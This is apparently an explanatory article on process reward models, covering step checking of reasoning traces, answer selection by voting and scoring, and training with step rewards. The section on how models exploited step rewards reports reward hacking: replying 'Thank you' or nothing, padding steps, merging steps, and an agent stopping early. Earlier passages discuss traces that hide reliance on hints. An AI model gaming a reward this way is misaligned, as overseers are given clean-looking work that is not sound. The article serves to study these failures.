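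In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller reproduces many of these experiments, calls the results "fairly messy," and concludes that other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection. Outsiders can't alter the activations of the most promising models, which belong to companies. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude has a small set of internal patterns that it can describe when asked and can use to think about a concept without writing it down. Claude is less able to report on the rest of its processing.

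In the injection experiments, the model noticed a planted word one time in five. Identifying what caused an answer is much harder, and the experiments didn't test it. A model's own account of why it wrote a step is therefore not a reliable way to confirm that the trace is faithful.

### What a step check still establishes

A valid argument supports its conclusion whatever produced it. If every step from 568° to 152° is correct, the answer is correct, even if the model copied it from an answer key. A proof that Lean accepts is sound however the model found it.

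A step checker can even expose a hint that the trace doesn't mention. The hints in Young's experiment pointed to wrong answers, and no valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A trace that argues for the hinted option must therefore contain a false or unsupported step, and a good enough checker would find it. This works best in mathematics. In law or medicine, a trace may weigh several considerations, and a small bias in each can change the conclusion without making any step clearly wrong.

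A step check does not reveal that a model relied on a hint when the hint is right, because every step in the trace can then be sound. It may also miss the influence of a cue on a contested question, such as whether to resettle refugees. A model can write a coherent case for either side, and the check does not test why the model chose the one it did.

A sound trace also does not show what the model will do next time. Suppose a model solves 100 problems with the answers in its prompt and writes a correct derivation for each. A checker should approve all 100 derivations, but the model might fail half of the next 100 problems if the answers are missing. To find out whether the model depends on a suspected cue, developers have to remove the cue and run the model again.

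Likewise, an error that a checker finds may not have caused the model's answer. The false identity explains why the written argument for 28 fails, but the model may have answered 28 for another reason. If so, teaching it the correct identity may not fix its answer to the next cosine problem.

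## Does picking answers by step scores make them more reliable?

A model that solves the same problem several times often gets different answers, and a PRM can help choose among them. Majority voting can also choose an answer, without a scorer, so step scores are worth computing only if they work better. The same procedures can also search for safer answers if the scorer measures harm.

### Voting, best-of-N and beam search

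Suppose a model solves the cosine problem seven times. In four attempts, it uses the false identity and gets 28. In two, it gets the right answer, 152. In the last, it makes a mistake in the first subtraction, which the PRM misses, and gets 148. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Solution scores | Number of solutions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.03 | 4 | 0.48 |
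| 152 (correct) | 0.80, 0.70 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 148 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

*Majority voting* picks the most common answer, here 28. It works when wrong answers are scattered but fails when many attempts share a mistake. *Best-of-N* picks the solution with the highest score, which gives 148. *Weighted voting* adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer. It returns 152 because the PRM gives low scores to the solutions with the common mistake that leads to 28, and only one solution makes the slip that leads to 148.

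These methods can only choose among answers the model produced, so their accuracy can't exceed *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

*Beam search* uses the scores earlier, while the model is still writing. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model writes K candidates for the first step.
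2. The scorer rates them, and the search keeps the best b.
3. The model writes K/b continuations of each, which makes K candidates again.
4. The search repeats this until it has b finished solutions.

Given eight candidates for step 2 of the cosine solution, a good PRM would drop those that use the false identity, so the model wouldn't continue them. But if the PRM scores the correct symmetry too low, the search drops that path too and can't recover it later.

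### The 2023 result

The case for PRMs began with best-of-N tests. Lightman and colleagues had a model built on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of the PRM's training data. They also tested their scorers on 100 solutions to each question from recent exams that the model couldn't have seen: three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions.

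| Test | Questions | PRM | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives 224 exam questions, but its table adds up to 234, and the PRM's overall score of 72.9% is consistent with the larger number. The exams are small, so the PRM's lead over voting in calculus is three questions, though its lead on the AMC is much larger. The outcome reward model (ORM) scored lower than plain voting on all three AP exams.

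On MATH, the PRM's advantage grew with the number of solutions. Weighted voting wasn't noticeably better than best-of-N, perhaps because this PRM already performed so much better than majority voting.

The two scorers had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they used the large PRM to label the same sets of solutions for training small scorers. At every training set size, scorers trained on step labels chose better among 500 solutions than scorers trained on whole-solution verdicts. Training on the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts also worked better than training on final-answer checks, since the PRM could reject a right answer with bad reasoning. This is good evidence that step labels help a scorer choose, although the experiment used only one family of models and a PRM instead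 of human labellers.

### Why best-of-N flatters a PRM

Best-of-N gives credit for a correct final answer even if the steps are wrong. Suppose that in the cos 630° version of the problem, only one solution reaches the correct answer, 90, and it uses the false identity. A PRM that gives the bad step a low score ranks this solution low, picks one with a wrong answer, and fails the test, while a PRM that misses the error passes.

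Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team argue that solutions with right answers but wrong steps inflate the results of weak PRMs. They tested PRMs on the solutions of this kind in ProcessBench. Averaged over the benchmark's four sets, the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM located the error in 14% of these solutions, and a PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 38%. The team's own 7B and 72B models located it in 54% and 58%.

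The clearest evidence is a comparison of two of the team's 72-billion-parameter scorers, a PRM and an ORM. Their best-of-N results were nearly equal, though the PRM was much better at finding errors. When each picked the best of eight solutions on seven benchmarks, the PRM was right 69.3% of the time and the ORM 68.9%. When each looked for the first error in ProcessBench, the PRM's F1 was 78.3 and the ORM's was 38.9.

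The choice of test can also shape the PRM. Developers compare training data, thresholds and ways of combining scores, and keep whatever does best. If they measure only best-of-N performance, they will tend to keep versions that recognise right answers, even if those versions don't give bad steps low scores. Zhang and colleagues think this has already happened. They point to the four open PRMs that often gave their lowest score to the final step, which makes them work much like ORMs.

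The training labels could explain the same pattern. Two of the four PRMs learned from labels on whole responses, and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM learned from Monte Carlo labels, which estimate whether a step will lead to a correct final answer. Comparing finished models can't separate the effect of those labels from that of tuning for best-of-N.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues instead favor tests closer to real use, such as best-of-N, because they find that a reward model's accuracy at telling good solutions from bad ones is too weak an indicator of its usefulness in practice. That is sensible for someone who needs only the answer, but it is the wrong test for someone who will rely on the reasoning. Researchers still use best-of-N. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared PRMs this way on MATH problems, using the last step's score as the score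 for the whole solution.

### Against voting in 2025

Few of the PRMs available in early 2025 beat majority voting. In the Qwen team's best-of-8 tests, majority voting was right 66.2% of the time, and at least one of the eight answers was right 74.7% of the time. All nine PRMs that came from other groups or that the team had trained on public data scored between 61.6% and 64.9%. The team's final 7B PRM reached 67.6%, which was 1.4 points better than voting. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have gained 8.5 points.

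Those solutions came from a small mathematics model. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, used the Qwen team's 72B PRM to choose among solutions from two much stronger reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results with 64 solutions per problem.

| | QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
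| Coverage | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority voting | 86.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| Best-of-64 with the PRM | 86.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| Best-of-64, scored by the solver itself | 90.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |

On AIME 2025, the PRM picked a wrong answer to five of the 30 problems even though a model had solved them at least once. A likely reason is that these models were better judges than the PRM. Both models score about 84 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

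Letting the solver score its own work did slightly better, but the gains were one or two problems per exam. On hard problems, picking a solution by these self-scores could be less reliable than picking one at random. For one problem from a Chinese olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its 64 solutions, and 10 of those 39 were right (26%). Of all 64 solutions, 19 were right (30%).

Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. *VersaPRM* reports that weighting DeepSeek-R1's votes by its step scores was slightly more accurate than ordinary voting on legal questions. *TrajSelector* scores steps with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters that uses the solver's internal representations. When choosing among 32 solutions, it was 4.61% more accurate than majority voting and 4.31% to 12.21% more accurate than other methods that use PRMs. This means the best of those other methods roughly matched majority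 voting, and the rest did worse.

### Combining scores with votes

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had found that some PRMs that lose to majority voting on their own beat it when their scores weight the votes. Montgomery and colleagues tested this combination on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Besides weighted voting they tried *pessimistic verification*, which gives each answer the score

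(average score of its solutions) − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where n of the N solutions reach that answer. The second term penalises answers with little support. In the cosine example, 152 gets 0.43, 148 gets 0.36 and 28 gets −0.07, so the right answer wins again.

| Choosing among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench maths | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
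| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Both combinations beat the vote on every test. The small scorer added only 2% to the computation, so the comparison with voting is at a nearly equal amount of computation. But it scored whole solutions, so the table provides more evidence about how to use a score than about whether step scores are better than outcome scores.

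Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from voting. On AIME 2025, voting added almost 15 points, and the step scores added about two more.

The best rule for picking an answer also depends on the PRM. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that one 7B PRM worked better when its scores were added up for each answer than when the single highest-scoring solution was picked, while a PRM from the Qwen team did about equally well either way.

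### Guiding the search

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested beam search on 23 sets of problems with a 7B Qwen solver and the Qwen team's 7B PRM. Beam search averaged 71.9%, compared with 72.7% for best-of-8 and 71.4% for majority voting. It also generated considerably more text than either, although dropping bad solutions early should save effort. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches, writes them out to the end and uses the results to decide where to look next, averaged 71.2%.

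The scores were less informative early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is a bigger problem for search, which relies on the scores most at early steps, than for best-of-N, which uses them only once the solution is complete. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a solver can still make a mistake after a correct opening step. The gap was measured with only one solver and one PRM.

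*VersaPRM* found that beam search beat majority voting in fields other than mathematics, and that tree search did even better. So guided search can help, but its results vary too much to assume that it will be worth the extra computation.

### PRISM: step marks that guide revision

PRISM, a method from March 2026, uses step marks to improve solutions as well as to choose among them. In the main tests, the open model gpt-oss-20b did all the work:

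1. The model writes ten solutions.
2. The same model, with a prompt to act as a strict auditor, marks each step +1 (correct), 0 (correct but trivial) or −1 (wrong or impossible to verify). It also gives a verdict on the final answer.
3. A formula turns the marks into a score. If a few solutions have most of the total score, PRISM copies them and discards weak ones, with a limit on the number of copies.
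4. The model revises each solution to fix the steps marked −1, or occasionally starts again with a different approach. PRISM always accepts a revision with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score.

PRISM repeats stages 2 to 4 five times and ends with a weighted vote.

The score uses r, the average step mark, with +1 counted as 1, 0 as 0.5 and −1 as 0. It is 0.3r if the auditor judges the final answer wrong, 0.6r if it can't tell, and 0.5 + 0.5r if it judges the answer right. If the auditor approves the first two of the cosine solution's five steps, rejects the other three and calls the answer wrong, r is 0.4 and the score is 0.12. Approving every step but calling the answer wrong would give 0.3, while rejecting every step but calling the answer right would give 0.5. The verdict on the answer therefore outweighs the step marks, which mainly rank solutions with the same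 verdict.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Cost of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over ten solutions | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
| Weighted vote over ten solutions | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

HMMT is another mathematics competition for high-school students. Recursive Self-Aggregation repeatedly merges groups of solutions into new ones and uses no step marks.

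Using the scores only to weight the vote made almost no difference. The large gains came with revision, and a method that revises without step marks did nearly as well for less money. Each average comes from three runs that differ by up to four points, so PRISM's lead on two of the three tests is weak evidence that the marks help. The table also doesn't include a majority vote at the same cost as PRISM, which would use nearly 80 solutions per problem instead of ten.

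Some direct evidence suggests that the step scores helped. PRISM's revisions corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong, and by a wider margin than most rival methods. Accuracy also rose when a larger model audited the steps. This fits the results for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, where the PRM was a weaker judge than the solver and did not improve the vote.

### When more attempts make the choice worse

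Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, which can be the result of a scoring mistake. Lightman and colleagues show a wrong solution that their PRM failed to catch. In the problem, two people each have a bag with five balls of different colours, and they pass one ball each way. The solution counts five ways to end with matching bags, but there are ten. Each line reads well, and a scorer that gives such a solution a near-perfect score will rank it above a correct but clumsier one.

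Solutions like this may be rare, but a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions to a problem are right, 79.5% are wrong in ways the scorer notices, and 0.5% are wrong but get a higher score than any right solution. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool has at least one right solution and no deceptive one, which has probability

0.995ᴺ − 0.795ᴺ.

| Number of solutions | Chance of picking a right answer |
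|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

More attempts help up to a point, because the pool is more likely to include a correct solution. After that, they mostly make it more likely that the scorer will give a wrong solution the highest score. Majority voting doesn't have this problem, because one such solution in 200 can't win a vote.

Real scorers make less regular mistakes, and the decline is usually milder. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the answers picked by Lightman and colleagues' ORM became slightly less accurate as the number of solutions rose, while those picked by their PRM stayed accurate even with 1,860 solutions. Montgomery and colleagues found that best-of-N tends to be less accurate than majority voting when there are many solutions to choose from.

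*Majority of the Bests* (2025) addresses this problem by drawing many small subsets from the pool, picking the highest-scoring solution in each, and choosing the most common answer among those picks. In the example, a random subset of 20 from the 1,000 solutions has about an 89% chance of yielding a correct pick, so the most common answer would almost certainly be correct.

A guided search uses the scorer at every step, so scoring errors have more chances to affect the result. If each selection has a 97% chance of keeping at least one path that can still succeed, only 54% of searches keep one through 20 selections. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two 7B solvers on the hardest MATH problems. With one finished solution, search guided by a PRM solved 2.5 percentage points more problems than a single unguided attempt. But with 32 finished solutions, the share of problems with at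 least one correct solution was 38 points lower than with 32 separate attempts. They also traced failures in searches guided by a related scorer trained on outcomes. In 77% to 89% of those failures, the search had discarded every workable path at some step.

These figures overstate the harm to a user, who needs one correct answer rather than a set of attempts that includes one. Separate attempts do well on coverage partly because they are varied. The PRMs were also trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels, which are among the noisiest.

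Search can also amplify a scorer's seemingly harmless biases. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* found that searches guided by one PRM used almost twice as many tokens as those guided by another, under the same nominal budget. The first PRM was trained on data with longer steps, so it probably favoured longer steps in the search.

### Where step scores pay

Step scores help most when the scorer is a better judge than the solver and correct solutions are rare. One MATH problem is to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The GPT-4 model solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly twice in 1,860. The PRM still picked out a correct solution, which voting could not have done with so few correct attempts. Voting isn't available for proofs, which have no short final answer to count, so some kind of scorer is the obvious way to choose among them.

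The 2025 evidence favours starting with majority voting when a strong reasoning model is solving ordinary competition problems. Weighting the votes with a small scorer takes little extra computation and usually raises accuracy by a point or two. Picking the top-scoring answer without voting is riskier, especially with a large pool or an unfamiliar subject. Guided search makes most sense when the user can generate only one or a few finished solutions.

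A scorer that writes critiques is worth using only when a lot of computation is available. Singhi and colleagues found that majority voting on MATH stopped improving at around 128 solutions, which is roughly when extra computation is better used for checking. Even then, they recommend increasing the number of solutions one and a half to two times as fast as the number of critiques per solution.

Reliability here means how often the final answer is right. The chosen solution can still contain a wrong step, particularly if the scorer doesn't penalize wrong steps that lead to right answers. If the reasoning will be reused, for example in teaching or as part of a longer proof, the solution needs a separate check for errors.

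## Does rewarding sound steps in training produce sounder reasoning?

A PRM that picks among finished solutions leaves the solver unchanged. Developers can also use step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the solver more likely to write steps the PRM scores highly. This can speed up training, but models often learn to earn the reward without reasoning any better.

### Which step earned the reward?

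Many reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to a problem and gives each one an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes every token in a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a model tries the cosine problem eight times and gets the right answer, 152, twice. The two right solutions each have an advantage of 1.73, and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. In a wrong solution, the sound steps 0 and 1 become less likely, along with the false identity. In the cos 630° version, where the false identity leads to the right answer, training makes the identity more likely. Working out which step deserves the reward is called the *credit assignment* problem.

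If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 5% chance of success, this happens 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of problems in a harder collection. One round of GRPO training reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

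Step rewards could help with both problems. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards, often giving distant ones less weight. A sound step can then earn credit even in a solution that fails.

### The first comparison, in 2022

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems in several ways. The process-supervised version imitated worked solutions written by people. The outcome-supervised version started with only five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and learned from those with the right answer.

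In testing, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. Human raters then checked 200 solutions from each version, all with correct answers, for reasoning errors.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
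| Outcome | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Process | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Process | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Process, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Process, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The first two versions were almost equally accurate, but the outcome-supervised one had reasoning errors in about 40 of its 200 right answers, compared with about 23 for the other. In one of these flawed answers, the model had to work out how many face masks a person uses in two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and correctly answered 12.

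The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The low end of each range counts only errors that both raters marked, and the high end counts errors that either marked. The ranges for the first two versions overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

That comparison also tests imitation of human steps, which is different from rewarding a model's own steps. The last two rows address the question more directly. In the PRM version, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and learned from the resulting solutions. The resulting model made about as many reasoning errors as the version trained with an ORM, and no fewer than the version that only used a PRM to choose among solutions.

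One reason may be that the ORM had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may happen only on problems where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The hardest problems in ProcessBench don't meet that condition.

They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise, partly for safety reasons. A system rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own, the system gets no reward for any later change in the users. The experiments with school problems couldn't test this.

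### Why DeepSeek trained R1 without a PRM

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to label steps accurately on a large scale.
3. A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process.

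DeepSeek's researchers found PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search. In large-scale training, they judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation, though they give no figures for this. They add that their failure doesn't rule out using PRMs to produce good reasoning models.

The first two reasons apply to any use of a PRM, and step labels have improved since then. The third matters much more in training than in ranking finished solutions, because training changes the solver in whatever direction raises the PRM's score. Even if the PRM rarely makes a particular mistake, the solver can learn to produce the steps that trigger it.

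### Why adding up step rewards invites exploitation

The table shows invented step scores for four solutions to the cosine problem. Each wrong solution contains the false identity, which scores 0.15.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, in five steps | 0.98, 0.97, 0.15, 0.60, 0.40 | 3.10 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, with step 1 split in two | 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.15, 0.60, 0.40 | 4.07 | 0.15 |
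| Wrong, with two restatements of the question | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.15, 0.60, 0.40 | 5.06 | 0.15 |
| Correct, in four steps | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.95 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, padding the wrong solution or splitting one of its steps earns more than solving the problem. Neither change helps if the reward is the minimum, because extra steps can't raise the lowest score. To get a higher reward, the solver has to fix the false identity or leave it out.

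Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE on this idea. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get none. To do this with ordinary training software, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then add up the results as usual. Low scores get most of the weight. With their setting of T = 0.1, the false identity in the five-step solution would get 91% of it.

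A real response of nine steps, three of planning and six of solving, illustrates the difference. The PRM gave high scores to the planning steps and negative scores to several of the solving steps. With summed rewards, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solving steps had negative advantages. Training on such responses teaches a model to plan and then stop. With the minimum form, all nine steps became less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

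In full training runs, the summed version collapsed at training step 25, even when the team also rewarded right answers. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The minimum version stayed stable for more than 200 steps. It also reached a given accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps needed when rewarding only right answers.

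The next table gives the minimum version's average scores on the same five tests. The version in the last column combined PRM scores with an answer key for only a tenth of the 8,000 training problems.

| Base model | Before training | Right answers only | PRM only | PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
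| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with a PRM therefore worked about as well as training with a full answer key, and combining the two worked best for all three models. The combined version's lead in the 53.3 result is fragile, though, because it comes mostly from one exam, where that version scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0. On the other four tests, the combined, PRM-only and answers-only versions averaged 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3. The scores also come from each model's best checkpoint, so they leave out any later collapse in performance.

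### How models exploited step rewards

Using the lowest step score as the reward only delayed exploitation. In one PRM-only run, the PRM's reward kept rising at step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every PRM-only experiment. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Such a reply contains no wrong step, so its lowest score can be high. A PRM that reads from left to right also can't detect that no solution will follow. Adding some rewards for right answers prevented the problem.

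In another version, the solver wrote its whole response as a single step. The team had compared each response with the average step reward in its group. This penalised responses with more steps, so the solver gained by avoiding step breaks, which left the PRM with only one step to score.

Agrawal and colleagues saw padding when they trained a model on the product of its step scores, with no reward for right answers. The PRM's scores rose quickly while accuracy stayed nearly flat. High-scoring wrong solutions tended to have more words and steps than low-scoring ones, and they overused certain stylistic and structural words. Multiplying scores should penalise extra steps, so adding up rewards can't explain this padding. The PRM seems to have given higher scores to long, orderly solutions.

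AI agents can exploit step rewards too. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with rewards for both its individual actions and its results. After 30 updates, the reward for actions was still rising but the reward for results was falling. The agent had learned to overdo a sensible behaviour, using tools to gather evidence, and often stopped before committing to a final result.

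The fix was to reduce the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On one type of editing task, this raised the score 0.141 above the untrained model's, compared with 0.050 for training on results alone. Step rewards may therefore be most useful early in training, when the model is still learning what good steps look like.

### PRIME: step rewards learned from answers

Another response to exploitation is to keep retraining the PRM as the solver changes. This normally requires constantly collecting new step labels, which would be far too expensive. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoid this expense with PRIME, a method whose reward model learns from final answers alone, like the checker trained with TIPS.

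PRIME compares two language models, a reward model and a fixed reference model. The reward for a token is

r = β log(p / q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the reward model and the reference model give to that token, and β is a constant. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.2, the reward is about 0.69β. If the two probabilities are the other way round, it is −0.69β.

The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training raises this score for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest. The reward model therefore learns to assign a reward to each token from final answers alone.

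Each round of training has four stages:

1. The solver writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The reward model learns from these new solutions and the results of the check.
3. The updated reward model gives a reward to each token.
4. The solver learns from those rewards together with the reward for the final answer.

PRIME addresses much of DeepSeek's case against PRMs. It scores tokens, which have clear boundaries, so nobody has to define a step or label steps. The reward model also keeps learning from the solver's latest output, which gives the solver less time to exploit any particular scoring mistake. Cui and colleagues found these continual updates essential to PRIME's success.

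PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples than training on outcomes alone and performed 6.9% better on challenging mathematics problems. The paper's larger figure, a 15.1% improvement over the model before reinforcement learning, also includes the effect of rewarding right answers. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, PRIME's model averaged 48.9, and their own answers-only model, built on the same base, averaged 48.3. This suggests a small advantage, but the comparison is rough because the two models had different training data.

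PRIME rewards whatever tends to appear in solutions with right answers, whether or not it is sound. It is unclear whether step labels would help. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, which introduced this kind of reward model, found that training on step-level data brought no further improvement.

### VeriGate: step rewards when every attempt fails

VeriGate, from May 2026, uses a PRM only where the answer check gives the model nothing to learn from. It trains with ordinary GRPO when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, and switches to the PRM when all of them fail. It then adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps and compares this total with the average for all the steps in the group.

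Agrawal and colleagues trained small models on MATH problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the averages for the 1.5B model:

| Rewards used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Right answers only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
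| VeriGate's step credit on every problem, with no answer check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without credit for later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper reports an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, but that figure is an average of relative gains. The absolute improvement is 3.0 percentage points, about two of which come from a single set of competition problems. For a 7B model, the reported 12% improvement corresponds to a rise from 42.0% to 43.6%. That model's largest relative gain was on the AIME, where it solved three problems instead of two.

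Restricting the PRM to failed groups made the most difference, by itself raising the product version's score from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's more detailed step credit added only about a point. VeriGate also scored about a point higher than the corrected version of GRPO, which uses no PRM.

Step scores did help when training used only hard problems. The team selected 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after one round of GRPO. Models trained on these problems averaged 14.9% on the six tests with rewards for right answers, 23.4% with the product of step scores, and 24.7% with VeriGate. Even so, VeriGate did no better here than ordinary GRPO had with the full set of problems.

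VeriGate still adds up step scores, which PURE was designed to avoid. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the totals in a group by the same amount doesn't change the advantages, so a style that inflates every solution's total equally isn't rewarded. But the proof doesn't cover padding in only some of the solutions. In the cosine example, the first step of the padded solution would have a total of 5.06, compared with 3.10 for the original, and would still get more credit. The answer check limits this problem because the PRM has no influence once any attempt succeeds.

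### Did the reasoning get sounder?

PURE's main results measure accuracy, and PRIME's main gains are on problem-solving tests, so neither shows whether the steps became sounder. The exploitation cases illustrate a broader concern that rewarding reasoning for looking sound may teach a model to write clean traces without behaving better. This would be especially serious if the reward were for safety.

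Agrawal and colleagues tried to test soundness with a second PRM that was not used in training. The table gives the average scores from both PRMs and the share of correct answers.

| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first model clearly learned to get high scores from one particular PRM, since the other PRM gave its work very low scores. The team also concludes that VeriGate improved the quality of reasoning. That is less certain, because the two models got equally few answers right and the second PRM came from *Math-Shepherd*, which is poor at finding errors on hard problems. Human raters, like those in the 2022 study, would have provided better evidence.

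### Steps that a fixed rule can check

If a program can check each step, training doesn't need a learned scorer, which the solver could learn to exploit. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, Findings of ACL 2026) applies this idea to reviews of medical evidence. Reviewers who combine the results of several clinical trials first judge each trial's *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. Official guidelines set out the criteria and how a reviewer's answers on them determine the rating.

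For example, a reviewer might have to say whether the trial assigned patients at random and whether staff could have predicted the next assignment. If a certain pair of answers means high risk under the guidelines, a program can reject a trace that contains those answers but ends with a low-risk rating. Training on the final rating alone would reward that trace whenever the rating happened to be right.

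Pronesti and colleagues call their rule-based checkers *verifiable process reward models*. Models trained with them reached F1 scores up to 20% higher than state-of-the-art models and 6.5% higher than models trained with rewards for the final outcome. The second comparison is more informative about the value of checking steps. The team also reports that the models' intermediate decisions agreed much more closely with their final ratings, and that the models made better use of evidence from the trials. These results are more direct evidence of sounder reasoning than a gain in accuracy.

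A rule can check whether a rating follows from the answers, but not whether the answers are true. A model might misread how a trial assigned its patients and then apply the guidelines correctly. The method also requires experts to have already written down the criteria and decision paths, which they have done for risk of bias but not for most questions people ask a language model.

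## Does step-level checking make answers safer?

Checking steps for errors doesn't alone make answers safer. A plan for a fraud can be logically coherent, and nothing in a PRM's mathematical training would lead it to score the plan's steps low. To make answers less harmful, a checker has to look for harm in the reasoning or the final answer. Several teams have built such checkers since 2025, mostly to train models to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

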